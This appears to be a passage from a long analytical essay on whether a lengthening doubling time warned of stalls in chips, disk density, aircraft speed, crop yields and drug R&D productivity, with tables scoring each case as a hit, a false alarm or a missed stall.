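If 90% of a program's work can be split among cores, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast as one core does, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Adding cores therefore did little for software that had to work through one step at a time, but much more for tasks such as graphics or answering thousands of separate web requests. Hennessy and colleagues argue that the main way left to make large improvements is to build specialised processors, which do a narrow class of calculations very efficiently.

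The clock stall mattered much less to buyers who could use the extra cores. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when they accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which firms rent processing time instead of buying machines. The decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, so anyone using the clock stall to forecast the price of computing would have predicted a slowdown more than a decade too early.

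Energy efficiency, the number of computations per unit of electricity, slowed sooner. In the best-known estimates, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues, it doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s until 2000, a pattern known as *Koomey's law*, and about every 2.6 years after that. Efficiency kept improving, but the gain over a decade fell from about 75-fold to 14-fold. The slowdown began about three years before clock speeds stalled and had related causes, but Koomey identified it only years later, so nobody could have used it as a warning.

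In 2012, Danowitz and colleagues also noted with concern that power savings from better chip design had stopped growing. Techniques such as switching off the clock in idle parts of a chip had cut power use to about an eighth of what a scaled-up 80386 would have needed.

### The scores

Progress in magnetic disks, which belong to the same industry as chips, clearly slowed before it stalled. The amount of data that fits on a given area of disk grew by about 30% a year before 1990, 60% after that, and 100% from 1996. Growth fell to about 40% a year between 2004 and 2011, which lengthened the doubling time from one year to two, and over the past decade it has been below 5%. The stall therefore began between 2011 and about 2015. An observer who needed two or three years to be sure of the first slowdown would have had four to nine years' notice of the stall.

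The chip measures in the table all depend on shrinking transistors, so four false alarms among them are weaker evidence than four from unrelated technologies would be.

| Measure | When growth slowed | When it stalled | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, first lengthening | From 1975 | No stall | None | False alarm |
| Transistors per chip, second lengthening | 2010s | No stall by 2025 | None so far | Too early to score |
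| Memory chip capacity | After 2000 | No stall | None | False alarm, though growth slowed further |
| Clock frequency | 1996–2000 among record-holders, then reversed; no usable sign at Intel | 2003 | None usable | Missed stall |
| Single-processor performance | 2003, and again in 2011 | No clear stall | None | False alarm, though growth slowed further |
| Energy efficiency | About 2000 | No stall | None | False alarm |
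| Cost of computation | Mid-2010s | No stall by 2023 | None so far | Too early to score |
| Magnetic disk density (not a chip) | About 2004 | 2011–2015 | 4–9 years | Hit |

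## Did aircraft speed slow before it stopped rising?

Airliner cruise speed stopped rising in 1958, right after some of the fastest growth in its history. The official air speed record levelled off in the mid-1960s, also after a burst of rapid growth. Both measures had slowed decades earlier, but growth then picked up again.

### Airliner cruise speed

Published speeds for the same aircraft differ, so the table gives two sets. One comes from a NASA study, *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* by Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), and the other from *The Geography of Transport Systems*, an online textbook. The growth rates are calculated from these speeds.

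| Airliner | First service | Cruise speed, NASA study (mph) | Cruise speed, online textbook (mph) | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 180 | 215 | |
| Douglas DC-7 | 1953 | 310 | 345 | about 3% |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 580 | 557 | 10–13% |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 590 | 564 | 0.1% |
| Boeing 787 | early 2010s | | 560 | none (it fell slightly) |

Cruise speed rose at a rate that would double it every 22 to 25 years in the piston era and every six or seven years during the switch to jets. At the 1958 to 1970 rate, doubling would take 500 years or more.

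Errors in such tables can hide a stall. The textbook lists the Airbus A380 of 2007 at 652 mph, which is nearly the speed of sound at cruising altitude. Ammous (2017), in *Slowdown*, gives Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound), or about 570 mph. The textbook's figure would show a false 16% rise since the 747. Rosenberg and colleagues put the last four-engined piston airliners at 310 mph in a table but at 500 mph in their text. Using the higher figure would hide most of the increase in speed from piston airliners to jets.

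Even the 707's speed is uncertain. Boeing gives 600 mph. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, from 2009, gives 525 knots (604 mph), compared with 480 to 510 knots (552 to 587 mph) for newer airliners. By the MIT figures, airliners have become slightly slower since 1958. Speeds have stalled whichever source is right, because no credible figure shows a change of much more than a tenth in either direction.

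Growth in airliner speed had slowed once before. Boeing's 80A, a biplane of about 1929, cruised at 125 mph, and its all-metal 247 reached 180 mph in 1933. The next generation, the four-engined Boeing 307 of 1940, reached only 200 mph. The doubling time had lengthened from about eight years to 46, far more than the 50% increase that counted as a sign of a stall in chips. But piston airliners were cruising at over 300 mph by the early 1950s, so anyone who predicted a stall in 1940 would have been wrong.

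### Why jets brought one large jump

Piston airliners were also approaching a limit on their speed. *Innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006) explains that a propeller quickly loses efficiency when its tips reach the speed of sound. The tips reach that speed well before the aircraft does. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, thrust drops off as the aircraft nears Mach 0.65 to 0.75. Jet engines removed that restriction.

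The next obstacle was drag. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it exceeds the speed of sound while the aircraft is still flying more slowly. Shock waves form and drag climbs steeply. Engineers can delay this by sweeping the wings backwards, because to a first approximation only the part of the airflow at right angles to the wing matters:

$$M_{\text{effective}} = M \cos \Lambda$$

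Here M is the aircraft's Mach number and Λ is the angle of sweep. The 707's wings were swept 35 degrees, so by this formula they would behave at Mach 0.85 roughly as if they were flying at Mach 0.70. Real wings gain less, and sweep only postpones the rise in drag.

Airliners needed both the swept wing and the jet engine to fly much faster. A swept wing didn't help an aircraft whose propellers couldn't push it fast enough, and a jet with straight wings met the drag rise at too low a speed. Rosenberg and colleagues call it fortuitous that the two inventions appeared at about the same time. Together they took airliners from about half the speed of sound to about 85% of it in a single generation. That was nearly all the speed available below the drag rise, so there were no intermediate years in which an observer could have seen the doubling time lengthen.

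Marginal returns gave no clear warning either. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet of 1952, cruised at 490 mph but cost more than twice as much per seat-mile to operate as the best piston airliners. The Boeing 707, introduced just before speeds stopped rising, was faster still and cost slightly less per seat-mile than the piston airliners.

Aircraft development time, one of the inputs, did rise, from as little as six months in 1917 to as much as seven or eight years by the jet age. But speeds kept rising throughout those four decades, so longer development times, like the rising heat of computer chips, suggested trouble though they could not be used to predict when progress would stall.

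### How the stall looked in 1965

By 1965 the fastest airliners had hardly gained any speed in seven years. An observer could have calculated that the doubling time had become very long, but would have had good reasons not to call it a stall.

One reason was that speed had always risen in steps. LeFevre (1962), in *Changes In Growth Rates of Domestic Passenger Air Transportation*, divided the history of American air travel into periods of about nine years, each dominated by one type of aircraft: three-engined airliners, then the DC-3, then four-engined piston aircraft, then jets. By that standard, seven years without a faster type was normal.

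A better reason was that supersonic airliners were already in development. Britain and France were developing Concorde, the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144, and President Kennedy had launched an American programme in 1963. By 1969 airlines had placed 122 orders for Boeing's supersonic 2707, according to Ammous. Boeing gave the 747 an upper deck partly because it expected the aircraft to carry cargo once passengers moved to supersonic flights.

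Concorde entered service in 1976, with a speed of 1,320 mph according to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* Whether it ended the stall depends on the measure. The speed of the fastest airliner in service was flat from 1958 to 1976, more than doubled with Concorde, and fell back when Concorde retired in 2003. The speed at which most passengers fly has been flat since the airlines replaced their piston aircraft. The second measure is more useful for most purposes, because British Airways and Air France operated only seven Concordes each. But a prediction in 1965 that no faster airliner would ever carry passengers would have been wrong.

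The stall in cruise speed therefore counts as a missed stall, because the early signs were absent in 1958. The flat years that followed became convincing evidence only in the 1970s, after the American supersonic airliner project had collapsed and Concorde had failed to enter wide use.

### The official speed record

Speed records avoid one problem with airliners, since a record-breaking aircraft doesn't have to make money. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* analysed the official records for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, using a Wikipedia list it had not checked. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until just before 1956. That year the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised it by about 300 mph, equal to 19 years of progress at the old rate. From then until 1965 the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year.

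Growth in the record speed also accelerated in percentage terms, but by less. According to Ammous, the record passed 100 mph in 1912, 200 in 1921 and 400 in 1931. The average gain of 16 mph a year implies that it passed 800 only in the early to mid-1950s. The doubling time therefore rose from nine or ten years to more than twenty, then fell to about seven and a half in the decade to 1965, when the record reached 2,070 mph.

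Aircraft speed records almost stopped rising after 1965. In July 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft flew at 2,193 mph, only 6% faster than the 1965 record, and this new record still stood more than forty years later.

By 1946, the speed record had not doubled in the fifteen years since it reached 400 mph, which showed that its doubling time had lengthened by half. No stall followed in the next ten years, so this was another false alarm. Growth was unusually fast in the decade before the real stall began. Growth in clock frequency also slowed, sped up and then stopped. In all three series, an observer who trusted the growth rate would have been most confident of further progress just before it ended.

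Aircraft could still go faster. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* describes the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that reached 4,520 mph. But very fast aircraft were difficult to build. At the SR-71's speed, friction with the air heated its skin to more than 600 degrees Fahrenheit, so Lockheed had to use titanium. The metal was so sensitive that chlorine in the tap water used for washing weakened the welds.

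More importantly, speed became less useful to air forces. In 1959 the White House cancelled a planned fleet of 62 B-70 bombers, designed to fly at Mach 3, largely because missiles could do the job. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 spy plane at 70,000 feet, the height planned for the B-70. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later refused to buy a fighter version of the SR-71 because he judged that slower, cheaper aircraft would be enough. Invention & Technology puts the practical limit for military aircraft at around Mach 2.5, below what engineers had already achieved. No one could have predicted from the speed record alone that air forces, the main customers for faster aircraft, were about to lose interest in more speed.

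### Why airliners stayed below the speed of sound

Drag explains why airliner speeds stopped rising where they did, but it did not rule out faster airliners. In *A New Phase in Aviation?*, Cockburn (1968) of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government research centre, argued that transport efficiency stays roughly constant above high subsonic speeds, with particularly favourable points near Mach 0.8 and Mach 3. On that view, a supersonic airliner was a reasonable next step, though it would have to skip the unattractive speeds in between.

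Several things made that step unattractive:

- **Fuel.** Shock waves carry away energy, so supersonic flight burns more fuel per passenger. The price of oil had been steady since 1947, and neither side in the American debate of 1970 foresaw how much it would rise.
- **Engines.** Newer engines send most of their air around the turbine instead of through it. They use less fuel, but work best at lower speeds. Mark Drela, the aeronautics professor who wrote MIT's explanation, adds that a slower airliner can have less wing sweep, which makes it lighter and cheaper.
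- **Noise.** The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft reach the ground as a loud boom. The chairman of American Airlines pointed out that a midnight flight from New York to California "would wake up ten million people en route".
- **Politics.** Environmental groups campaigned against the American supersonic airliner, and other critics objected to the government's plan to lend it $1.3 billion. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted against it by 215 to 204. Many countries also banned supersonic flight over land.

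Ammous doubts that economics killed supersonic travel. He argues that many rich passengers would pay to halve a long flight, and blames governments for controlling the projects and yielding to popular campaigns. The close vote supports him to some extent, since a swing of six votes would have kept the American project alive. The airlines' 122 orders for Boeing's aircraft are weaker evidence of demand, because they came before the oil price rose. He concedes that reliable figures for Concorde's profits are hard to find. Drela calls the sonic boom "pretty much a show-stopper" but names fuel economy as the main reason ordinary airliners don't fly faster.

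No one could have seen any of these causes in the speed curve in advance. Drag's only visible effect on the curve was to flatten it, which looked the same as a pause between generations of aircraft. An engineer could have predicted the drag rise from aerodynamics, but only roughly, because early wind tunnels worked badly near the speed of sound. Rosenberg and colleagues note that tunnel tests sometimes exaggerated the increase in drag. The public reaction to noise, the vote and the price of oil were outside aerodynamics.

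Engines and wings kept improving after 1958, but manufacturers used the improvements to carry more people more cheaply. The 747 cruised only 10 mph faster than the 707, but it provided three times as many seat-miles per hour and cost 30% less per seat-mile to operate. According to the IPCC's *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments*, the fuel efficiency of new airliners improved by about 70% between 1950 and 1997.

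### What forecasters expected

Cockburn wrote in 1968 that military and civil aircraft speeds had been doubling every decade for more than 50 years. Airliner speeds had doubled only about every 13 years since the DC-3, but speed records fit the rule well. Extending the rule from the 707's 580 mph in 1958 gives about 1,330 mph for 1970, almost exactly Concorde's speed. Concorde first flew in 1969, so the rule must have seemed to forecasters at the time to be working.

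Cockburn did not rely on it. He argued that the causes of the exponential growth had changed and that forecasters needed a new basis for prediction. He correctly expected subsonic aircraft to remain the mainstay of aviation for many years, but was wrong to expect supersonic aircraft to meet a growing demand on long international routes. Romberg, of the Boeing Airplane Company, went further and thought that supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul traffic.

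Some forecasters used an *envelope curve*, a line that touches the S-curves of successive generations of a technology. Each S-curve flattens, but the envelope can keep rising as new generations take over. LeFevre applied the method to passenger traffic by fitting an S-curve to each nine-year period and drawing an envelope through the curves' inflection points. He used it to forecast that American domestic traffic would more than double between 1960 and 1970, and that the envelope would reach its own inflection point in 1975.

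An envelope drawn through airliner speeds in 1958 would have shown no such bend, because the latest generation had brought the largest increase in speed. Using an envelope helps forecasters avoid mistaking the end of one generation for the end of progress, which would have been useful in 1940, but it assumes that another generation will follow.

More elaborate models came late. Murthy and Staib (1984), in *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*, evaluated eight ways of forecasting top speed, but by then the record had stood for eight years. Fitting a model to the plateau afterwards does not show that it could have predicted the plateau in 1965. *Forecasting airplane technologies* warns that commercial aircraft are especially hard to forecast because so many outside factors affect them, and the supersonic projects are a good example.

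In 1999 the IPCC predicted that physics and cost would keep the average cruise speed of the civil fleet from rising significantly beyond 500 knots in the next 50 years. That has held so far, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since 2003. The American company Boom is developing one, called Overture, and flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025. That June President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the American ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with noise limits. A repeal would open many more routes to a supersonic airliner, but its operators would still have to pay for the extra fuel needed to fly that fast.

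## Are slowing crop yields a sign of a ceiling?

A crop that gains 2 bushels an acre every year grows by 3.3% a year when it yields 60 bushels and by 1.1% when it yields 180. Its doubling time triples, from about 21 years to 62, even though farmers gain as much each year as they ever did. (For corn, also called maize, one bushel an acre is about 63 kilograms a hectare.)

The same thing happens to anything that improves in a straight line. If the yield is y and it rises by a fixed amount c each year, then:

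$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{c}{y} \qquad\qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{0.693\,y}{c}$$

Since y rises by c every year, the doubling time lengthens by 0.693 years, or about eight months, every year, whatever the crop. For chips and aircraft, a doubling time that lengthened by half counted as a sign of a stall. When yield grows in a straight line, its doubling time lengthens by half as soon as the yield has risen by half, whether or not there is a ceiling.

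### American corn

US corn follows this pattern closely. Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman found in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends* (2013) that average yields rose by a steady 114 kilograms a hectare each year from 1965 to 2011, or about 1.8 bushels an acre. Their figures imply a yield of about 157 bushels an acre in 2010, which puts the trend line at about 76 bushels in 1965 and, extended to 2025, at 185. The official averages in the US Department of Agriculture's *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026) are 179.3 bushels for 2024 and a record 186.5 for 2025. Along the trend line, growth fell from 2.4% a year in 1965 to 1.0% in 2025, and the doubling time rose from 29 years to 70.

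An exponential curve fitted the data up to 2011 slightly better than the line. Grassini and colleagues still preferred the line, because the yearly gain hadn't changed and exponential curves did badly for most other crops. Their exponential fits for the Corn Belt had yields rising by about 35% between 2010 and 2030, which would put the national average near 197 bushels in 2025. Two harvests are too few to be sure, but so far the line has been closer. More ambitious forecasts were far too high. Steady percentage growth towards one widely publicised goal, 20 tonnes a hectare by 2030, would have required about 268 bushels by 2025.

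The two shapes are hard to tell apart over shorter periods. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* fitted exponentials reasonably well to about thirty years of corn data, with growth of 1.2% to 2.4% a year.

Linear growth in yields also accounts for much of the drop in the corn yield growth rate that Bloom and colleagues reported. A steady gain of 1.8 bushels would by itself have cut the growth rate by 47% between 1969 and 2009.

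### Testing for a real plateau

Because percentage growth falls automatically, agronomists look for a change in the yearly gain in kilograms. Grassini and colleagues fitted six curves to 36 records of rice, wheat and corn yields, mostly national averages for 1965 to 2010. The six were a straight line, an exponential, two straight segments with different slopes, a flat stretch followed by a rise, a gradual bend into a plateau, and a straight rise that stops abruptly. The last of these turned out to matter most:

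$$y = \begin{cases} a + b\,t & \text{before year } t_0 \\ a + b\,t_0 & \text{from year } t_0 \text{ on} \end{cases}$$

Grassini and colleagues chose only curves whose parameters were all significant at the 1% level. Among these, they favoured curves with small errors, few parameters, and residuals that didn't drift up or down over time. One curve beat the rest by at least 5% in 22 of the 36 records. In the others, they usually kept the best two.

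They found plateaus in 14 records, including rice in China, South Korea and California and wheat in much of northwest Europe. In two more, rice in Indonesia and corn in China, yields were still rising but the yearly gain had dropped by more than 60%. These 16 cases produced 31% of the world's rice, wheat and corn, with 21% from those on plateaus and 10% from those slowing. Ten records followed a linear trend throughout. In another eleven, the yearly gain had increased, as with rice in Vietnam after 1979 and corn in Brazil after 1990.

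These results also show that a lengthening doubling time reveals little about crop yields. In 29 of the records, yields had grown by more than 1% a year on average. Percentage growth fell between 1990 and 2010 in all 29, but yields had plateaued, or their annual gain in kilograms had slowed, in only about 12.

A yield plateau takes years to confirm. Grassini and colleagues cut each yield record off at the break in its trend, then added the later years back one at a time until the plateau became statistically significant. This took 4 to 18 flat years, typically about 8 where the weather is favorable and 13 to 18 where it is harsh. Yearly swings in yield are large compared with the trend. US corn yields rose by 7.2 bushels per acre between 2024 and 2025, equal to four years of normal gains, and USDA's *Crop Production* (2026) forecast in May that winter wheat yields would fall 13% in a single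 year.

Whether a study finds a plateau can also depend on the year its data start. A Dutch study with data starting in 1979 concluded that wheat yields in the Netherlands were still rising. Grassini and colleagues started in 1965 and found a plateau from 1993. The earlier start gave them 29 years of steady gains, rather than 15, to compare with the flat years.

Global results are similar when measured by land area instead of production. Across about 13,500 districts and other political units, yields were no longer improving by 2008 on 39% of wheat land, 37% of rice land, 30% of corn land and 24% of soybean land. Grassini and colleagues distrust maps of these local trends because the local figures partly come from coarser regional averages, some of the highlighted places grow very little of the crop, and one of the fitted curves, a cubic, has no biological justification.

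Studies of the same crop in the same country can disagree widely. In the district count, French corn yields were still rising on about 90% of the land. Grassini and colleagues found a plateau, but they had only seven years of data after the break. The district count also found no improvement on 79% of China's rice land and 56% of its wheat land. *Patterns of Cereal Yield Growth across China from 1980 to 2010* used similar categories and found stagnation on about half of the rice land and only 16% of the wheat land.

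Yields of all four crops were still rising worldwide. *Yield Trends Are Insufficient to Double Global Crop Production by 2050* (Ray, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) estimates non-compounding gains ranging from 0.9% a year for wheat to 1.6% for corn.

### Which plateaus lasted

Researchers have followed the European wheat plateaus most closely, and none has clearly ended. The table shows the fits from *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments* (Silva, Rijk and colleagues, 2026).

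| Wheat yields | Yearly gain before the break (kg per hectare) | Break | Level since then (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Europe | 120 | 1996 | 7.4 |
| Netherlands | 130 | 1997 | 8.7 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 1998 | 7.9 |
| France | 120 | 1998 | 7.3 |
| Germany | 120 | 2000 | 7.7 |

Laidig and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops*, detected a plateau in Germany that began in 1999, but it was no longer statistically significant when they added the 2013 and 2014 harvests. Silva and colleagues found it again with several more years of data, so it would have been wrong to conclude in 2014 that the stall was over.

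*Yield trends, variability and stagnation analysis of major crops in France* (Schauberger et al., 2018) identified departments where yields had grown by less than about 0.25% a year since 1997. By that measure, winter wheat was probably stagnating on 66% of its area. So wheat yields plateaued in much of France but not all of it, and the Dutch pattern is similar. In the Netherlands, farm yields between 1994 and 2016 were flat in the southwest but still rose by about 50 kilograms a year in the northeast and centre.

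Growth in winter wheat yields on the southern Great Plains of the United States has also failed to recover, though it may have slowed gradually instead of stopping at once. Science Societies, a group of American crop and soil science associations, describes an analysis by Boehm and colleagues that runs to 2024. The yields of new breeding lines stopped improving relative to Kharkof, an old variety, in 2000. For yields on farms, a gradual slowdown fitted the data better than a sudden break.

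Grassini and colleagues said that no yield in their study resumed its old rise after a significant plateau. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of their six curves could represent a rise, a plateau and a second rise. The later data on European wheat are more convincing. However, a flat decade may not indicate a ceiling. Irrigated corn yields in the western Corn Belt showed no significant gain from 2002 to 2011, but the national average corn yield has stayed on its trend line since.

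### Yield potential and the yield gap

Grassini and colleagues suspected that the plateaus came from a biological ceiling. A variety's *yield potential* is what it would produce with ample water and nutrients and no losses to pests, weeds or disease. The *yield gap* is the difference between this potential and what farmers harvest. For unirrigated fields, agronomists usually calculate the potential using actual rainfall.

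Photosynthesis sets the potential, because a plant builds its grain with energy from sunlight:

$$\text{potential yield} \propto \text{sunlight} \times \text{share captured} \times \text{conversion efficiency} \times \text{share of growth that becomes grain}$$

Latitude and the length of the season largely fix how much sunlight a crop receives. Its leaves can capture at most all of that light, and it can't put all of its growth into grain because it also needs roots, stems and leaves. The remaining factor is how efficiently the plant turns light into new growth, which breeders find hard to improve. In Silva and colleagues' simulations of a modern Dutch wheat, potential yield rose with sunlight up to about 12.6 tonnes a hectare and then levelled off.

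Farmers rarely reach the potential yield, and agronomists commonly expect farm yields to level off at about 70% to 80% of it. To close the last part of the gap, a farmer has to get many things right at once, and the extra labour, cost and risk can outweigh the extra grain. Silva and colleagues compared simulations with the real harvests of 141 fields in Flevoland, one of the best farming regions in the Netherlands. The simulated potential averaged 11.4 tonnes and the harvest averaged 8.5 tonnes, or 75% of the potential.

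The ceiling was rising, though this does look like good evidence that one exists. In well-managed Dutch trials, yields of new wheat varieties rose from about 8 tonnes a hectare in 1972 to 12 after 2010. Breeders had lengthened the period in which the grain fills, moved it closer to the longest days of the year, and made the plants use light more efficiently. Carbon dioxide also helped, since plants use it to grow. In the simulations, each extra part per million of it added about 30 kilograms a hectare to the potential yield.

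### Why European wheat stopped improving

Silva and colleagues estimated the yield gains that better varieties and a changing climate should have produced in the Netherlands between 1994 and 2016. They subtracted the actual gains on farms from this estimate and attributed the shortfall to farm management.

| Dutch region | Expected from better varieties | Expected from climate and carbon dioxide | Actual gain on farms | Shortfall |
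|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 74 | 45 | 52 | 67 |
| Centre | 84 | 60 | 45 | 99 |
| Southwest | 81 | 26 | −7 | 114 |

If farmers in the southwest had kept their yields at 75% of the rising potential, those yields would have grown by about 80 kilograms per hectare each year. They didn't grow at all, so nearness to the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

The estimate for better varieties may be too high. Moser (2026), in *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated*, describes research by a team that includes Grassini, using data on 849 wheat varieties from Argentina, France, Britain and the United States. The yield advantage of new varieties over old ones grew by 73 kilograms a year, but only about half of this came from higher potential. The rest came from *maintenance breeding*, which replaces varieties whose yields are falling because of new diseases and a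 changing climate. Halving the gains from breeding in the Dutch table would cut the shortfalls to 30, 57 and 74 kilograms, but the potential would still have been rising faster than farm yields in every region.

A shortfall found by subtraction could also include anything the model left out, such as extreme weather, but field data from Flevoland support the explanation based on management. Lack of water reduced yields very little there, lack of nitrogen reduced them by about half a tonne, and other factors reduced them by 2.3 tonnes. Silva and colleagues suspect that the main reason is economic. Dutch farmers make more money from crops such as potatoes, and grow wheat in between. They often plant the wheat late, in soil that heavy harvesting machinery has compacted and that carries diseases from other crops.

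Fertiliser limits, a popular explanation for Europe's plateau, don't fit the Dutch evidence well. Recommended nitrogen rates for wheat rose from 80–100 kilograms a hectare in the 1980s to more than 200, and most of the fields in Flevoland received enough to reach their potential. Environmental rules may still have held yields back in other ways, for example by restricting pesticides.

Weather probably mattered more in France. Brisson and colleagues (2010), in *Why are wheat yields stagnating in Europe?*, found that breeding had not slowed, but that from 1990 heat during grain filling and drought during stem growth had cancelled part of the gains. *A study of genetic progress due to selection reveals a negative effect of climate change on bread wheat yield in France* also found that yields in variety trials had stagnated along with farm yields, but rose steadily once the analysis removed the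 effect of good and bad years. For Europe as a whole, an earlier study cited by Silva and colleagues attributed only about 10% of the slowdown in wheat and barley yields to trends in temperature and rainfall.

None of this rules out a future ceiling. Silva and colleagues mention a recent report from Germany, the first of its kind, of a possible limit to the genetic potential of wheat. But the evidence points more to weather and farm economics than to a limit on photosynthesis as the cause of the stall that began in the 1990s.

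### The scores

The scores use the same threshold and ten-year limit as for chips, and the dates of the signs come from the fitted lines.

| Crop | Doubling time longer by half | Fall in yearly gain before the stall | Stall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US corn, from 1965 | About 1986 | None | None by 2025 | False alarm |
| Northwest European wheat, from 1961 | About 1974 | None | From 1996 | False alarm, then a missed stall |

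An observer who restarted the count in 1974 would have seen a second sign for European wheat in about 1995, just before the stall. The timing would have been luck, because the date of the sign depends only on where the count starts. The same procedure gives a second sign for US corn in about 2017, which is still too recent to judge.

Yearly gains are a better measure for crops, but they gave no warning either. European wheat yields rose in a nearly straight line and then stopped, much as airliner speeds did. Confirming the plateau would have taken about eight flat years, so observers could not have been sure of it until about 2004. A gradual bend fitted Dutch wheat yields almost as well as a sudden stop, so the weather may have hidden a short slowdown.

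Returns to research fell whether or not crop yields stalled. Between 1981 and 2000, spending on agricultural research rose by 58% in the United States, where corn yields continued their usual gains, and tripled in China, where rice yields stalled.

### Closing yield gaps as a warning

In *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk* (2024), Gerber, Ray and colleagues tested a different sign of a ceiling on ten crops around the world. For each place they estimated an *attainable yield*, which only the best 5% of land with similar climate, soil and irrigation exceeds. It usually lies 15% to 25% below the biological potential. They checked whether yields were more likely to stagnate between 2000 and 2012 in districts where farmers had been catching up with the attainable yield between 1986 and 2000.

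Districts with closing gaps were more likely to stagnate for every crop except oil palm. A closing gap made stagnation 1.78 times as likely for sugar cane and 3.75 times as likely for soybeans, with the other crops in between. If 20% of districts without closing gaps stagnated (an invented figure), between 36% and 75% of those with closing gaps would, depending on the crop. The pattern also held among the districts with the fastest-growing yields, so it wasn't just the result of unusually good years ending. The data covered districts whether or not they later stagnated, so the test could reveal false alarms as well as correct warnings.

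How fast the gap was closing predicted stagnation better than the size of the gap or the district's own yield record did, at least when the gap is measured against the best yield that farmers currently achieve.

That kind of ceiling can stop rising for the same reasons that yields on ordinary farms do. Gerber and colleagues place much of Europe's wheat land under "ceiling pressure", their term for land where the yield gap is closing or the attainable yield has stopped rising. In the Dutch trials, by contrast, potential yield kept rising. Both findings can be right if the best commercial farms stopped improving along with the rest.

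By their classification, 84% of the world's rice land was under ceiling pressure, compared with 56% for wheat and 25% for corn. Investment may explain part of the difference. The value of corn and soybean production nearly quadrupled over the period they compared, while that of wheat and rice about doubled, and the crops that gained more value probably attracted more investment in better varieties and methods. If the trends of 2000 to 2010 continued, farmers would close the gap between their yields and the ceiling by 2030 on land that grows 51% of the rice in Bangladesh, 34% in Vietnam and 11% in Indonesia.

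## Did falling drug productivity foretell a stall?

In 2010, drug companies produced about a hundredth as many new medicines per research dollar as in 1950. Bloom and colleagues found no fall as large in chips or crops. Yet the number of new medicines each year never collapsed, and since 2010 it has roughly doubled.

The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and his colleagues described this trend in 2012 in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* and called it *Eroom's law*, "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that many drug research tools meanwhile became vastly cheaper.

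### Building the ratio

The numerator is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in a year. The denominator is everything the drug and biotechnology industries spend on research, including the cost of failures:

$$\text{drugs per billion dollars} = \frac{\text{new drugs approved in year } t}{\text{research spending in year } t - L \text{, in constant dollars}}$$

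L is the lag between spending and approval. Drugs take years to develop, so this year's approvals come from earlier budgets. While spending grows steadily, the choice of lag changes the ratio's level but not how fast it falls. If spending grows by 7.7% a year, for example, a five-year lag raises every value by nearly half. The 2012 paper found much the same trend with different lags. But if budgets stop growing, a ratio with no lag stops falling at once, years before the first drugs from the frozen budgets arrive.

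The adjustment for inflation matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers' pay rises 1.5% a year faster than other prices. After sixty years, an inflation-adjusted dollar buys about 40% as much of a researcher's time. Measured per researcher, the hundredfold fall becomes about 40-fold, or a halving every 11 years. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for wages and found an 11-fold fall between 1970 and 2007, whereas Eroom's law implies a 17-fold fall over the same period.

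The inverse of this ratio is the average cost of a new drug, which had reached $2.17 billion by 2010, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. Estimates that start from individual drugs vary widely. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* describes one with a median of just under $1 billion, based on public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and another of about $2.8 billion, based on confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies. Mixing the two methods in one chart could create or hide a trend.

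The number of drugs approved each year has been much steadier than the number approved per dollar of research spending. Munos (2009), of the drug company Eli Lilly, counted about 1,200 new drugs since 1950, or roughly 20 a year, and concluded that output had been essentially constant. The industry was then spending about $50 billion a year on research, and the FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2008.

### When would a falling return become a stall?

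Approvals per year measure the speed of progress. The stock of drugs that doctors can prescribe better represents the level of the technology. This stock grew in a roughly straight line, as crop yields did, so its doubling time lengthened automatically. In a stall, the stock would hardly grow for many years, for example because the FDA approved fewer than five new drugs a year for a decade.

Drug approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar fell by about 7.7% a year, so real spending had to grow by 7.7% a year, doubling every nine years, to keep approvals level. Spending can't keep growing that fast forever. Richard Jones, the physicist who writes Soft Machines, calculated that if the trend continued, a single drug would cost more than the world's entire output by 2329. He called this extrapolation ludicrous.

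If budgets stopped growing, the result would depend on why the ratio had been falling. The table starts from 20 approvals a year and leaves out the lag.

| Why the ratio falls | Approvals a year after 9 years | After 18 years | After 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder each year, whatever companies discover | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Each new drug makes the next one harder to find | 12 | 8 | 6 |
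| Budgets are so large that extra money buys little | 20 | 20 | 20 |

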